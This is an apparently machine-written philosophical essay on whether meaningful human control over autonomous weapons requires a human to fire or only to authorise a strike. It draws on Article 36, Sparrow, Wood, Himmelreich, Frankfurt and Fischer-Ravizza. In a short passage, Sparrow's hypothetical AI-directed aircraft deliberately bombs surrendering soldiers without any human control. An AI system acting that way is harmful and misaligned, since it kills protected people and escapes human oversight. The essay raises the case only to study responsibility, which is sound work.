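# Whether Meaningful Human Control Requires Performing an Act or Only Authorising It

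## Human control over machines that act

Meaningful human control is the standard that humans, not machines, stay in control of important decisions, especially decisions to use force, in a way that keeps those humans responsible. It began as a demand about weapons, and researchers have since applied it to medicine, driverless cars and artificial intelligence in general. The ethicist Wood (2026) notes that both critics and defenders of autonomous weapons accept some version of it. They disagree about whether the human must carry out the act herself or may authorise a machine, or another person, to do it.

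In one kind of missile strike on a parked truck, an operator watches the truck through a drone's camera, decides to attack, aims and fires. In another, software picks the truck out of the camera feed and shows it on a screen as a proposed target. The operator looks at it and presses "approve", and the machine does the aiming, timing and release. In both cases, a human makes a decision and presses something, and the missile destroys the truck. Most people would say without much thought that the operator who fires is in control. They would probably want to know more about the operator who approves, such as what she could see, how long she had and whether she could have refused.

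### Where the phrase came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Richard Moyes, managing partner of Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons law. In 2013 the British government told parliament that weapons would "always be under human control", but a doctrine note from its Ministry of Defence two years earlier was less clear. The ministry imagined an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. It wrote that if a human then authorised an attack, the attack would be no different from one by a manned aircraft. But it added that letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", and that this too could be "entirely legal".

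Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) was a reply to that small step. A human always sets some of the parameters of a mission, even for a fully autonomous weapon, so a promise of "human control" alone excludes very little. The group therefore asked for meaningful human control over each individual attack and set out three minimum requirements. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's effects. A human operator must start the attack by a "positive action". The people who assess the information and execute the attack must be accountable for the outcome. The group did not say whether the positive action has to be firing or could be approving. It objected to the aircraft that fires without asking anyone, but not to the supervisor who authorises an attack. Article 36 (2015) added that control has to be more than a person pressing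 a button on a computer's instruction.

The fullest early statement is a briefing for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. There Roff and Moyes, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), derived the requirement from two premises:

- People broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control whatsoever.
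- A human who simply presses a "fire" button in response to a computer's indications, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not have control in any substantive sense.

Roff and Moyes offer the first premise as a report of what people think, without arguing for it. The second matters more for the choice between performing and authorising. It implies that carrying out the act is not enough for control, because the person who presses the "fire" button does fire the weapon. Neither premise makes carrying out the act necessary, and Roff and Moyes leave open how far from it, in distance or time, the human may be. They think control needs some timely human action, and they say that a weapon may not move from one attack to the next unless a human orders it to. An order is an authorisation, so on the plainest reading their standard allows a human to control an attack that she does not carry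 out.

In *Magnifying human confusion* (2024), a post for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Heather Roff writes that meaningful human control concerned the processes and rules by which humans govern the use of weapons, and was never a demand for physical control over them. She points out that nobody has physical control over a weapon after releasing it, whether it is a slingshot or a nuclear missile. She also recalls that Moyes privately called the phrase a "political concept", meant to bring states to the negotiating table. Her account is one founder's recollection years after the event. It fits the early texts fairly well, though the 2013 demand for a positive action by an operator comes closer to requiring physical control than her summary suggests.

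UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, observed that people had begun to use the phrase "meaningful human control" without saying what the human should control: the weapon system, its critical functions (selecting and attacking targets), or each attack. The Geneva talks have since moved to "context-appropriate human judgment and control", though forty-two states still backed the older wording in September 2025, according to The Cove, an Australian Army site.

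### What the human does, and when she can step in

Performing an act means carrying it out oneself, as when the person who decides to fire also fires. Authorising it means giving an order, permission or approval on which another person or a machine then acts. Supervising is weaker than either, because the system acts without waiting for the supervisor, who watches it and can stop it.

Military writers more often talk about a "loop". In Wood's version, a human is in the loop when she has a direct role in the system's decisions. She is on the loop when the system carries out its missions without her input but she can override it at any time, and out of the loop (Wood writes "off") when she can neither guide nor override it after launch. These terms usefully sort systems by when a human can step in, but they describe little of what she does. The operator who fires at the truck and the operator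 who presses "approve" are both in the loop. Being in the loop also doesn't guarantee control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) point out in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that a person can be present and able to affect part of a process but lack the information or options to affect the part that matters.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Several definitions share this core, but the Australian Army Research Centre notes that states have not agreed on a single definition. Wood reads the term broadly, including purely mechanical devices and the defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles, some of which militaries have used for decades. He also warns against taking words like "select" too seriously, since he thinks these machines execute processes and do not make decisions.

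A brain–machine interface turns brain signals into commands for a machine. Himmelreich, in *Agency and Embodiment*, gives the example of a person who controls a drone this way. If she fires its missile, she seems to perform the act although no part of her body moves, so performing an act may not require using one's hands.

### The responsibility gap

Much of the pressure for human control comes from a worry about blame. A responsibility gap occurs when a machine does harm that a human would have been responsible for, and nobody is responsible. The argument that such gaps exist goes back to Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). We can fairly hold a person responsible only for what she controls. With an ordinary machine, the operator can learn from the manual what the machine will do, so control passes from the manufacturer to her. But a machine that learns in use changes its own rules,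 so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do, and neither has enough control to be held responsible for it.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) considers who could be held responsible for deaths caused by autonomous weapons. The programmer may have warned the buyers of the weapon's limits, and in any case could not foresee what a system that learns from experience would do. The commander's orders influence the machine but do not determine its actions. Sparrow holds that responsibility requires at least the possibility of punishment, and the machine cannot be punished because it cannot suffer. Since a just war requires that someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it, he concludes that deploying such weapons is wrong.

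Sparrow's argument depends on the claim that the humans lack control, but his support for that claim is weaker than the rest of the argument. He grants that if a weapon's autonomy only means that it sometimes hits the wrong thing, the commander is responsible, as she is for a stray artillery shell. The responsibility gap arises only when the machine is "really choosing" its targets, and he admits that what this adds to unpredictability remains somewhat mysterious. In a later article, Himmelreich rejects the claim and argues that a commander can have enough control, though whether that is right depends on what control is.

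Sparrow considered the obvious remedy of having a human approve every use of lethal force. He thought it would work for a while, but combat keeps speeding up and an enemy can jam the link between the weapon and its overseer, so militaries will be under pressure to drop the requirement.

### Performing and control can come apart

If performing an act and controlling it are different things, there are four ways to combine them.

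A person can both perform an act and control it, as the crews of Britain's armed Reaper drones appear to have done in Afghanistan. By October 2012 British Reapers had released 293 Hellfire missiles and 52 laser-guided bombs. The government told parliament that every release required a command from the flight crew, who followed the same rules of engagement as crews of manned aircraft and had positively identified the target. If this is accurate, the crews fired the weapons themselves and knew what they were firing at.

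A person can also perform an act without controlling it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow the example of someone whose only task is to push a button by reflex when a light goes on. If the button launches a missile, she launches it, but she doesn't know its target and has no basis for refusing. Real cases are less clear-cut. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot whose computer interprets the radar data and shows her icons marked as friend or foe. She fires at a target that the computer has wrongly marked as foe. Unlike the button-pusher, she is trained and can hold fire, so she has some control. How much she has depends on whether she had any way of telling that the icon might be wrong.

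The disputed cases are those in which a person has control without performing the act. Wood gives the example of a thermostat that he sets to 72 degrees Fahrenheit, which then switches the heating and cooling without further action from him. In a harder version, the thermostat learns, adjusts the room to how warm he feels, and takes instructions only in the early morning. One day he wears a thick sweater, the thermostat lowers the temperature, and a visiting colleague with a medical condition suffers as a result. Wood concludes that he controlled the thermostat all along but used that control carelessly. He likewise argues that a commander whose anti-tank weapon cannot tell a tank from a bulldozer controls it by keeping it away from building sites and limiting where and when it operates, even if nobody can call it back.

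Article 36 would not accept that, because no human orders the particular attack. Wood replies that requiring direct human control over every individual attack amounts to a ban, and would also forbid missile defences that hardly anyone objects to. Neither side requires a human to do the firing, but they disagree about how specific her authorisation has to be. Other critics doubt that even a specific authorisation is worth much. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let its language models serve in fully autonomous weapons, which escalated a dispute with the US Department of Defense. *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (Opinio Juris, 2026) objects that such a line treats the mere presence of a human who authorises as the central safeguard. In Gaza and Ukraine, software already proposes targets to humans who then decide, and it is unclear how much judgement those humans exercise.

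Finally, a human may neither perform the act nor control it. Sparrow imagines an aircraft directed by an artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs a column of surrendering soldiers, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. It makes no targeting error, and its orders are clear. No human drops the bombs, and Sparrow supposes that no human controls the choice. He compares the machine to a child soldier, who is too independent for the officers who send him into battle to control, but too young to be responsible himself. Anyone who agrees with Wood that machines make no decisions will doubt that such a weapon is possible.

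Landmines show how hard it is to decide whether a real weapon is under meaningful human control. Sparrow says that when an army lays anti-personnel mines, no one takes responsibility for the decision about who gets killed. Wood counts anti-tank mines among the weapons that a careful user can meaningfully control. They disagree partly because they are discussing different mines, but they also want humans to control different things. Sparrow asks who decided that a particular person should die, while Wood asks whether the user could limit what kind of thing the weapon would hit, and where.

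### Who did it, who controlled it, who is responsible

Whether a person controls a decision and whether that person is morally responsible for it are separate questions, but the usual statements of the principle of meaningful human control treat them as one. In the version that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote, humans should remain "in control of, and thus morally responsible for" decisions about lethal force. The inference from control to responsibility needs a further premise, which this version leaves out. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that some forms of legal liability require only a simple causal connection to the harm, while criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity.

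Matthias describes a case in which someone performs an act with very little control over it. A technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with poor visibility and radio signals that take twenty minutes to arrive, when it falls into a hole. She drove it there in the ordinary sense, but nobody holds her responsible, and society absorbs the loss. Under military law, a commander can have control without performing the act. If she has effective control over her soldiers and fails to prevent or punish their crimes, she is responsible for that failure even though the soldiers did the killing.

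The commander's case poses a problem for any argument that responsibility requires performing the act. Even if someone must always be responsible for a killing, and responsibility requires control, it does not follow that the responsible person must have pulled the trigger. That conclusion needs a further premise, for instance that only the person who performs an act controls it, and the law of command rests on the opposite assumption.

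The question of who did it has had less attention than the other two. *Who acts?* (2026), a paper for a British international studies conference, complains in its abstract that research on military AI has focused on human control and left agency under-theorised. The question of who did it may also be more than one question. Himmelreich asks separately who is the agent of an action, who performs it, and whose body moves. When a spokesperson reads out a president's statement, the president may be an agent of delivering it, while the spokesperson performs the action and makes the movements. When a drone flies a patrol that its pilot has programmed, the pilot may be both agent and performer, but only the drone moves.

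## Whether acting requires moving one's own body

Philosophers of action want to know what separates the things a person does from the things that merely happen to her. Her arm can go up because she raises it, or because someone tickles her in her sleep. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* explains that they most often start from Wittgenstein's question about what is left over when you subtract the fact that her arm goes up from the fact that she raises it. Because this example involves a moving body, it can easily suggest that acting always requires bodily movement. If it did, a person who fired a drone's missile through a brain–machine interface would not be acting. On a strict version of the idea, a commander could never be the agent of a strike that her soldiers carry out.

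Himmelreich states the strict version in order to attack it. His name for it is the Embodiment View, and it sets three conditions on being the agent of an act:

- **E1.** A person is the agent of an act only if she performs it.
- **E2.** She performs it only if her body moves.
- **E3.** Her "body" means her biological body.

He uses "performs" to mean roughly what people ordinarily mean by "does". He assumes only two things about agency, both of which he thinks rival theories accept. Every act has at least one agent (he calls this Closure), and every agent has mental states of some kind, such as beliefs, desires or intentions (Intentional Systems). Someone who pours milk into her coffee meets all three conditions, since she does the pouring and her own arm moves.

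The view matters to him because some philosophers argue that groups such as companies and states cannot be agents, since they have no bodies and have to rely on others to act for them. A commander has a body but relies on others in much the same way, so if this reliance disqualifies groups, it may disqualify her too.

The Embodiment View is plainly false as a claim about all acts, as Himmelreich says early on. A person who makes a decision, adds up some numbers or imagines a tree is doing something without moving her body. Omissions mostly involve no movement either. Someone can sit still while failing to help a friend, as can an operator who watches a weapon head for its target and does not stop it. The view is at least tempting as a narrower claim about what philosophers call overt acts, which are neither purely mental nor omissions, such as shutting a door or firing a gun.

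### What Davidson, Steward and Tuomela say about the body

Donald Davidson wrote in 1971 that "all primitive actions are bodily movements". A primitive action is one that a person does not do by doing something else. In one of his best-known examples, someone flips a switch, and by doing so turns on the light and alerts a burglar. Davidson counts this as one act with three descriptions. The person moves her body, and we can also truly describe what she did by the effects of that movement. He concluded that we "never do more than move our bodies", and that the rest is up to nature. Kirk Ludwig later used the claim about primitive actions in an argument against group agency, taking "bodily movement" to mean the movement of no more than one human body.

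Davidson asked readers to interpret "bodily movement" generously, so that it covers standing fast and mental acts such as deciding and computing. On that reading, a person who sits motionless and sends a command by thought has made a "bodily movement", and very little of E2 remains.

Helen Steward holds that animals, when they act, always in fact move their bodies or "effect changes in" them. Someone who works a machine by changing the activity of her own brain satisfies that. But in *Responses* (2013), a set of replies to critics, Steward denies that this is a definition of agency. She compares it with the claim that vision converts patterns of light into signals in neurons, which is true of the creatures we know but, as a definition, would rule out sight in a creature without neurons. She also imagines a world in which, whenever the wind is in the east, she can move tables at will as casually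 as she now moves her arm, and she wants to leave open that this would be agency. Her 2012 book said that an agent has a body and can make it move in various ways, and that only creatures with a biological origin move themselves. She concedes that the book failed to separate the claim about actual animals from a definition of agency.

Raimo Tuomela said in 1989 that persons have biological bodies and perform bodily actions, and that collectives, which lack both, are not self-sufficient agents. His claim is about collectives, so it leaves open whether a person sometimes acts without moving their own body.

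Himmelreich acknowledges that he isn't aiming for a charitable reading of philosophers such as Davidson and Steward, but says the Embodiment View is worth refuting because other people's arguments depend on it. That seems fair, but it means that a counterexample to the view damages the case against group agency more than it damages Davidson's or Steward's positions.

### Jim and Twin Jim

In the counterexample, Twin Jim wants to smash a window in an old garden shed, so he throws a stone at it and the glass breaks. Jim wants to break the same sort of window, but he uses a ball-shooting machine that he controls through a brain–machine interface, just as he can control his arm. The machine fires and the window breaks. Such interfaces exist. *Brain-Computer Interface tool use and the Contemplation Conundrum* describes Noland Arbaugh, the first patient with a Neuralink brain implant, who moves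 chess pieces on a computer using only neural signals.

Himmelreich's argument, slightly rearranged, runs as follows:

1. Breaking the window is an act in Jim's case, because it is one in Twin Jim's.
2. Every act has an agent.
3. The agent is either Jim or the machine.
4. The machine is not the agent, because it has no mental states.
5. So Jim is the agent.
6. Jim's biological body does not move.
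7. So, if the Embodiment View is true, Jim is not the agent.

The fifth and seventh lines contradict each other, so if the premises are true, the Embodiment View is false. The argument is valid, and few people would deny that an act needs an agent, but the other premises need more defence.

### Is breaking the window something Jim does?

Himmelreich defends the comparison by saying that only the tool has changed, and that a change of tools should not settle whether there is an act. This understates the difference, because Twin Jim uses his arm while Jim moves nothing, and whether that matters is what is in dispute. A defender of the Embodiment View can say that Twin Jim breaks the window, whereas Jim only fills the machine and so brings the breaking about. Jim's breaking of the window would then be a consequence of an act, not an act itself. Himmelreich, who credits this objection to Daniel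 Stoljar, replies that it comes with no argument. He adds that it seems to assume there is at most one act in each case, and he sees neither a compelling argument nor a clear intuition for that assumption.

The reply overlooks well-known arguments for counting only one act. Elizabeth Anscombe described a man who moves a lever up and down, pumps poisoned water to a house and so poisons the people in it. She and Davidson count a single act under several descriptions. The main rival view counts a separate act for each property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, on this view, a man who pumps water at noon while smiling has engaged in three different pumpings. Many philosophers find that hard to accept, though the one-act view has odd results of its own.

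The one-act view doesn't help the objector. If Twin Jim's breaking of the window is his throw, described by its effect, then Jim's breaking of the window is whatever he did to set off the machine, described the same way. The objection depends on an ambiguity that Jennifer Hornsby identified in her 1980 book *Actions* and that Steward (2001) explains in *Do Actions Occur Inside the Body?*. Verbs such as "move", "boil" and "shake" have two uses. If Alf moves a plate, then the plate moves, and "the movement of the plate" might refer to what Alf did or to what the plate did. "Break" works the same way. In both stories, the window's breaking is a consequence and the man's breaking it is an act. The premise therefore still holds, and this is a better reason to accept it than the one Himmelreich gives.

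The objection reflects a more general worry that once acts reach beyond the skin, it becomes hard to say where they stop. Ford (2018), in *The Province of Human Agency*, distinguishes three views of what agency is a power to affect. Volitionalists say it is one's own will, corporealists one's own body, and materialists the material one is working on, such as the apple one is peeling. Ford is a materialist, and on his view Jim's act can easily reach the window. Tschögl (2024), in *Three Fronts of Intentional Action*, objects that Ford explains why an act does not end at the skin but has no principled way of saying where it does end. The other two views at least give a clear answer, even if it is questionable.

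This seems right, and it matters more as the chain between person and result gets longer. A shed window breaks at once, but a missile may kill people in the next building whom the operator knew nothing about, and someone then has to decide whether killing them was part of what she did. This difficulty is no worse for Jim than for Twin Jim, whose stone might also have gone through the window and hit someone. Drawing the line at the skin is also harder for a corporealist than it may seem. A passage on Leiter Reports (2011), a philosophy blog, points out that people can walk or run only on a surface, so even these bodily acts involve part of the world outside the body.

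### Could Jim and the machine be acting together?

A third possibility, besides Jim or the machine acting alone, is that they act jointly. Himmelreich rejects this because every participant in a joint act must have some kind of mental state, and the machine has none.

Himmelreich's assumption that agents have mental states excludes the machine both as sole agent and as partner. For a machine that shoots balls, this is surely correct. The machine breaks the window only in the loose sense that a fire burns a log, and neither acts even in the way that ants do when they build a nest. The assumption is less secure as a general rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* notes that beings incapable of intentional action seem able to show genuine agency. If some agents had no mental states, Himmelreich would need another reason to exclude the machine. He could probably find one for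 Jim's machine, which does nothing until Jim tells it to, but it would be harder to find one for an autonomous weapon that picks its own target.

### Does Jim's body really stay still?

Himmelreich counts as bodily movement only a change in the region of space that the body visibly occupies. Jim's brain is part of his body and changes when he sends the command, but under this definition forming an intention is not a movement. The definition is close to ordinary usage, and anyone who rejected it to defend the claim that acting requires moving one's body would have to say that people move whenever they think.

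A better objection is that Jim has to use his arms to position and load the machine. Himmelreich replies that Jim could do all this and then decide not to break the window, so preparing and breaking are two separate acts, and Jim doesn't move his body during the second. The reply works in Jim's case because he still has something to do after loading the machine.

The example would not work if the device fired by itself ten minutes after Jim loaded it and nobody could stop it. Loading it would then be the last thing Jim did, and if he broke the window at all, he did it by moving his hands ten minutes before the device fired. Whether a person's body moves in an act can therefore depend on when she makes her last contribution. Someone who launches a weapon that will later select its own target has moved her body, but a long time may pass before the weapon hits anything.

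Himmelreich does not raise a difficulty with his use of the word "overt". He takes Jim's case to show that the Embodiment View fails even for overt acts, but he also writes that what makes an act overt is that it involves the movement of one's body. By that definition Jim's act isn't overt, and a defender could class it as a mental act, which everyone already agrees requires no movement. Himmelreich needs "overt" to mean something like "making a change in the world outside the agent". In that sense Jim's act is as overt as Twin Jim's, since both break a window. A defender who still calls Jim's act mental keeps the wording of her view but concedes that people can break windows, and presumably fire missiles, by mental acts.

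### Three ways to act without one's body

The three claims can't all be true, but their contradiction doesn't show which is false. Himmelreich gives them up one at a time, and each time a different kind of act becomes possible.

Without E1, a person can be the agent of an act that someone else performs on her behalf, which is called a proxy action. Hobbes had this idea when he distinguished the "author" of an act from its "actor", and he gave the example of an attorney who represents a client in court. Without E2, a person can perform an act herself while something other than her body moves, which is called an extended action. Without E3, the thing that moves can count as part of her body even though it is not part of her biological body, which is called an extended movement.

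| Kind of act | Claim given up | Who is the agent | Who performs it | Whose body moves | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bodily act | None | The person | The person | Her own biological body | Twin Jim throws a stone |
| Proxy action | E1 | The person | Someone else | The other's | A spokesperson reads out a president's statement |
| Extended action | E2 | The person | The person | A tool's or another's | Jim fires the machine |
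| Extended movement | E3 | The person | The person | Her own, in the form of an artificial part | Someone moves a prosthetic arm by thought |

The difference between extended action and extended movement depends on what counts as part of the agent's body. Himmelreich finds it plausible that a prosthetic arm does, if it is permanently attached and its wearer can move it without having to think about how. He also imagines Jake, a paraplegic who logs in to an artificial humanoid body that nobody else can use. While logged in, Jake perceives everything from that body and is unaware of his biological one, so one could say that he has two bodies and uses them at different times. Jim's ball-shooting machine is a less likely candidate, since it isn't connected to him in the right way. But the philosopher David Armstrong suggested that a body might be just those objects that are under an agent's control,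 however she is connected to them. On that definition, the machine would be part of Jim's body, and a drone would be part of its pilot's. That seems too broad, but the exact boundary matters little here, because the person performs the act herself in both extended action and extended movement.

Proxy action is the category that matters for authorising, but the case of Jim does not support it. Giving up E2 is enough to remove the contradiction, so someone could accept the whole argument and still insist on E1, that nobody is the agent of an act she does not perform. Himmelreich relies on examples for proxy action, and he says he does not go as far as arguing that any of the three kinds exists.

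One of Himmelreich's examples is a mafia commander who forces a subordinate to steal a diamond ring. He describes the commander as an agent of the theft, and the subordinate as someone who performs it without being morally responsible. It is natural to hold the commander responsible, but most people would probably also say that the subordinate stole the ring and has a very good excuse, which makes him an agent of the theft too. Himmelreich leaves room for this, since an act can have more than one agent and there may be two acts, one of which is the subordinate's. The example supports the modest claim that a person can be an agent of something that another performs, but it doesn't show that the one who performs it is a mere instrument.

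It is also unsettled what makes the first person an agent in such cases. Ludwig's account of proxies requires her to authorise the other person to act for her. Authorising is itself something she does, so proxy action understood this way is compatible with E1 and does not refute the Embodiment View. Himmelreich allows that agency might consist in authorisation or in something else, which he doesn't specify.

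### Theories on which acting is willing or trying

The argument about Jim does not work against philosophers who never thought acting consists in moving the body. In *Moral Obligation*, Prichard rejects the natural thought that to act is to cause some change. He says that causing a change may require an activity but is not itself one. On his view, when a person moves her hand, the activity is mental. She is dimly aware of it, and the word for it is "willing". He thinks willing cannot be defined, though we can tell it apart from desiring or resolving.

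What a person wills, on his account, is always a change, such as a movement of her hand. She cannot will an action. If acting is willing, then to will an action would be to will a willing, and that willing would need an object in turn, and so on without end. Prichard draws several consequences:

- Someone whose hand is paralysed or numb with cold can will it to move, and she then does the same sort of thing as someone whose hand obeys.
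- Nothing restricts willing to one's own body. A person can will a table to slide towards her, and a spectator at a football match may will a player to run faster.
- Even when her hand does move, she has not caused this directly. If she directly caused anything, it was a change in her brain.

The last point removes much of the contrast between Jim and Twin Jim. Twin Jim's arm is already some way along a chain of causes that starts in his brain, and Jim's machine is part of a similar chain with different steps.

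Hornsby held in *Actions* that every act is a trying, and that acts take place inside the body, where they cause the muscles to contract. But she also thought that many acts are movings of the body. As Steward reconstructs her reasoning, almost all acts are, with exceptions such as doing mental arithmetic or standing still in a game of musical statues. Jim would have to be another exception. Few philosophers followed Hornsby in placing acts inside the body, because this seems to make them invisible, and we appear to see people doing things all the time. Steward avoids this problem by distinguishing the causes of a movement from the causing of it. Switches click inside a washing machine and cause the clothes to spin, but the whole machine spins them, and anyone can watch it do so. In the same way, a person's act is her causing of some movement, and it happens where she is.

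McGinn's blog post *Action and Trying* argues against giving the body any special place in action. A physiotherapist asks a paralysed patient to move her arm. She tries, and nothing happens. Her arm has failed to move, just as a weight that was too heavy would have, so McGinn counts it as part of the rest of nature, outside what she can directly do. He asks what we should say about an arm that is partly prosthetic, or about someone who always carries a gun in her hand. He concludes that we never do more than try, and that in principle a mind with no body could act if it had the right causal link to the world. He then qualifies this by adding that in creatures like us the brain has to represent the body in detail in order to move it. He therefore ends by treating a human act as a conscious trying together with the brain's triggering of the muscles.

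Other philosophers deny that there is any such starting point. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Ruben thinks in *The Metaphysics of Action* that there are no tryings. He identifies the act of melting some chocolate with the chocolate's melting, so on his view many acts happen far from the agent's body. Michael Thompson argues against the idea of a most basic act. Someone who intentionally pushes a stone across a yard also intentionally pushes it halfway, and a quarter of the way, and there is always some smaller act by which she does the larger one. If Thompson is right, neither bodily movements nor tryings are the basic acts from which all others are built.

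The paralysed patient is good evidence that a person can be active while her body is still, but weaker evidence that willing or trying is all that anyone ever strictly does. The stronger claim has the awkward implication that the operator who fires at a truck, the operator who approves the attack and the commander who orders it all strictly do the same kind of thing, which is to will some change. How close each of them is to the explosion would make no difference to the theory. A volitionalist who wants to separate performing from authorising therefore has to look at what comes between the willing and the result, such as whether a second person also has to will something before the missile flies.

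### Being the agent of an act and controlling it

All of this concerns who the agent of an act is. In Jim's case, agency and control go together because Himmelreich stipulates that Jim controls the machine just as he can control his arm, so the result can easily seem to be about control too.

In other cases, agency and control do not go together. On Davidson's account, the person who flips the switch is the agent of alerting the burglar. She didn't know that there was a burglar and had no means of choosing whether to alert him, so it would be strange to say that she controlled whether he was alerted. Inferring control from agency therefore requires a further premise, and the simplest one, that people control everything of which they are the agents, is false in this case. A person can also have control without being the agent, as the commander who could have stopped her soldiers' crimes did.

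Someone who thinks that a human must carry out every killing in person can therefore accept the whole argument about Jim. He does perform his act, so the argument is compatible with her view that control requires performing the act. But she must then accept that a person can perform an act without moving their body, and that a soldier who fires a missile by thought alone would meet her requirement as fully as one who pulls a trigger.

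## What it takes to control an outcome

A person can be the agent of something she does not control, so control needs its own account, and philosophers have offered several. None of the main accounts requires the person in control to carry out the act herself, and only one mentions bodily movement, which it could leave out. The accounts differ on what she needs instead: the ability to step in, a decision that responds to reasons, a machine that responds to reasons, or an order on which the outcome depends.

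### The driver who coasts downhill

Harry Frankfurt argued in *The Problem of Action* (1978) that a movement is something a person does if he guides it while it happens, whatever caused it. *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* (Di Nucci, 2013) quotes Frankfurt's best-known example. A driver coasting downhill is satisfied with the car's speed and direction, so he never touches the controls. Frankfurt says the driver is still guiding the car, because he is "prepared to intervene if necessary" and could do so more or less effectively.

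The driver must therefore be ready and able to intervene, but he need not do anything while the car rolls. Di Nucci calls guidance a passive form of control. He thinks a theory of action needs one, because defining action by control would be circular if controlling were itself an action.

The corrections also have to be the person's own. Carter, in a paper on Frankfurt's account, gives the example of a pupil that widens when the light fades. Some mechanism is adjusting the pupil, but the person is not guiding it. Similarly, a missile that corrects its own course is under its operator's guidance only if she can correct it herself.

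Frankfurt was explaining bodily action, but the car is not part of the driver's body, so a person can guide things outside their own body. The driver would presumably brake with his foot, but only because cars are built that way. A driver who could brake by thought would be guiding the car just as well.

Applied to weapons, this test lets a person be in control without acting, but only while she is able and ready to intervene. A supervisor who watches a weapon and can stop it passes, even if she never does anything. A commander fails from the moment of launch if nobody can call the weapon back, however carefully she chose where to send it. Wood's careful user of anti-tank weapons would also fail, although Wood counts him as in control. If the driver had fallen asleep, he would have failed because he was no longer ready to intervene, even though the car might have rolled down exactly the same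 path and looked no different from outside.

### Guidance control and regulative control

Frankfurt's driver could have changed what the car did. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza deny that control always requires this. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998) they say that a person has regulative control if she could have acted otherwise or brought about something else. Guidance control does not require such an alternative. The usual example is a driving lesson in a car with two sets of controls. The student turns right. The instructor would have forced the car to the right if she had tried to go left, but he does nothing. The student could not have made the car go anywhere else, so she lacks regulative control over where it goes. But she steers it there for her own reasons, which gives her guidance control.

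Frankfurt himself had used cases of this kind in 1969 to argue that a person can be responsible for something she could not have avoided. In another paper, Di Nucci argues that this is incompatible with what Frankfurt later said about guidance. It is easy to see why. The student is not in a position to intervene effectively, so by the standard of the coasting driver she isn't guiding the car. Fischer and Ravizza avoid the problem by defining guidance control through the process that actually led to the action. A person has guidance control over an action if that process meets two conditions:

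- **It responds to reasons.** In many circumstances it would recognise good reasons to act differently, and in at least some it would lead her to act on them.
- **It is her own.** She sees that her decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame her for this, and she bases both views on her evidence.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an agoraphobic man who sees someone in the street whom he could safely help. He recognises the reason to go out but cannot act on it, so he does not control whether he stays in. Someone who has been brainwashed may respond to reasons well, but the process by which she does so isn't her own. They also discuss a person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. She chose to rely on a procedure she knew was random, so she cannot blame the coin. A commander who relies on a machine she knows to be fallible is in a similar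 position.

A decision to approve a strike can meet these conditions as easily as a decision to fire, because none of them concerns the body. In *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, Fischer extends the account to omissions, so it can also cover an operator who does nothing and lets a weapon carry on.

Bodily movement is relevant only to control over consequences. Van de Poel and Sand (2023), in *Responsibility beyond Control*, explain that Fischer and Ravizza distinguish a consequence together with the way it came about ("the mayor was killed by me") from one that could have come about in other ways ("the mayor was killed"). I have guidance control over the mayor's being killed by me if I have guidance control over some act of mine and can reasonably be expected to believe that it will or may result in her death. Guidance control over whether she dies at all also requires that "a different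 bodily movement would result in a different upshot". To test this, we hold fixed the process that actually led to her death and ignore other possible causes that did not operate.

Van de Poel and Sand describe the condition for control as responsiveness to the agent's action. This does not require the agent to perform the act itself. Pressing "approve" and giving a spoken order are also bodily movements, and a strike can depend on either as much as on pulling a trigger. The condition would apply equally well to a command sent by thought.

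Performing an act in person is not enough to pass the test either, as a case van de Poel and Sand take from Gunnar Björnsson shows. Three people, unaware of one another, each pour a substance into a lake, and two portions are enough to poison it. If any one of them had held back, the lake would still have been poisoned, so by the test none of them controlled whether it was. Yet most people would hold all three responsible. Van de Poel and Sand suggest it might be enough if a person's act makes the difference in at least one possible scenario, such as one where only one other person pours. They admit this may be too weak. The same problem would arise if a strike needed two approvals and three officers gave theirs.

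### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt Fischer and Ravizza's two conditions to machines. They treat the machine as part of the process by which people decide and act, so that the process now includes software, operators, designers and institutions. They then propose two necessary conditions of meaningful human control:

- **Tracking.** The system must be demonstrably and verifiably responsive to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances.
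- **Tracing.** At least one human who designs or uses the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and how it may affect the world. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately react to her because of those effects.

The idea of tracking comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. On his view, a person knows something only if her belief tracks the truth, meaning that she would believe it if it were true and would not if it were false. A weapon has to track both the facts and the reasons of the humans behind it. If children walk up to the target, the weapon must detect them and change what it does, because those humans have reason not to kill children. Getting the right results so far does not prove that a system tracks these facts and reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that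 learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without a mistake by looking for snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

They say that tracking can hold "no matter how many system levels, models, software, or devices" stand between the human and the effect, so they clearly reject the idea that control requires carrying out the act. A system may also track the reasons of its designers or of legislators instead of the operator's.

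Tracing extends the way we think about a drunk driver. He may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but his responsibility goes back to his decision to drink. With machines, several people may make the relevant decisions, and control can be lost as a result. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for how it is used, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what it can do. Together they have everything that tracing requires, but no single person does, so the weapon is outside meaningful human control.

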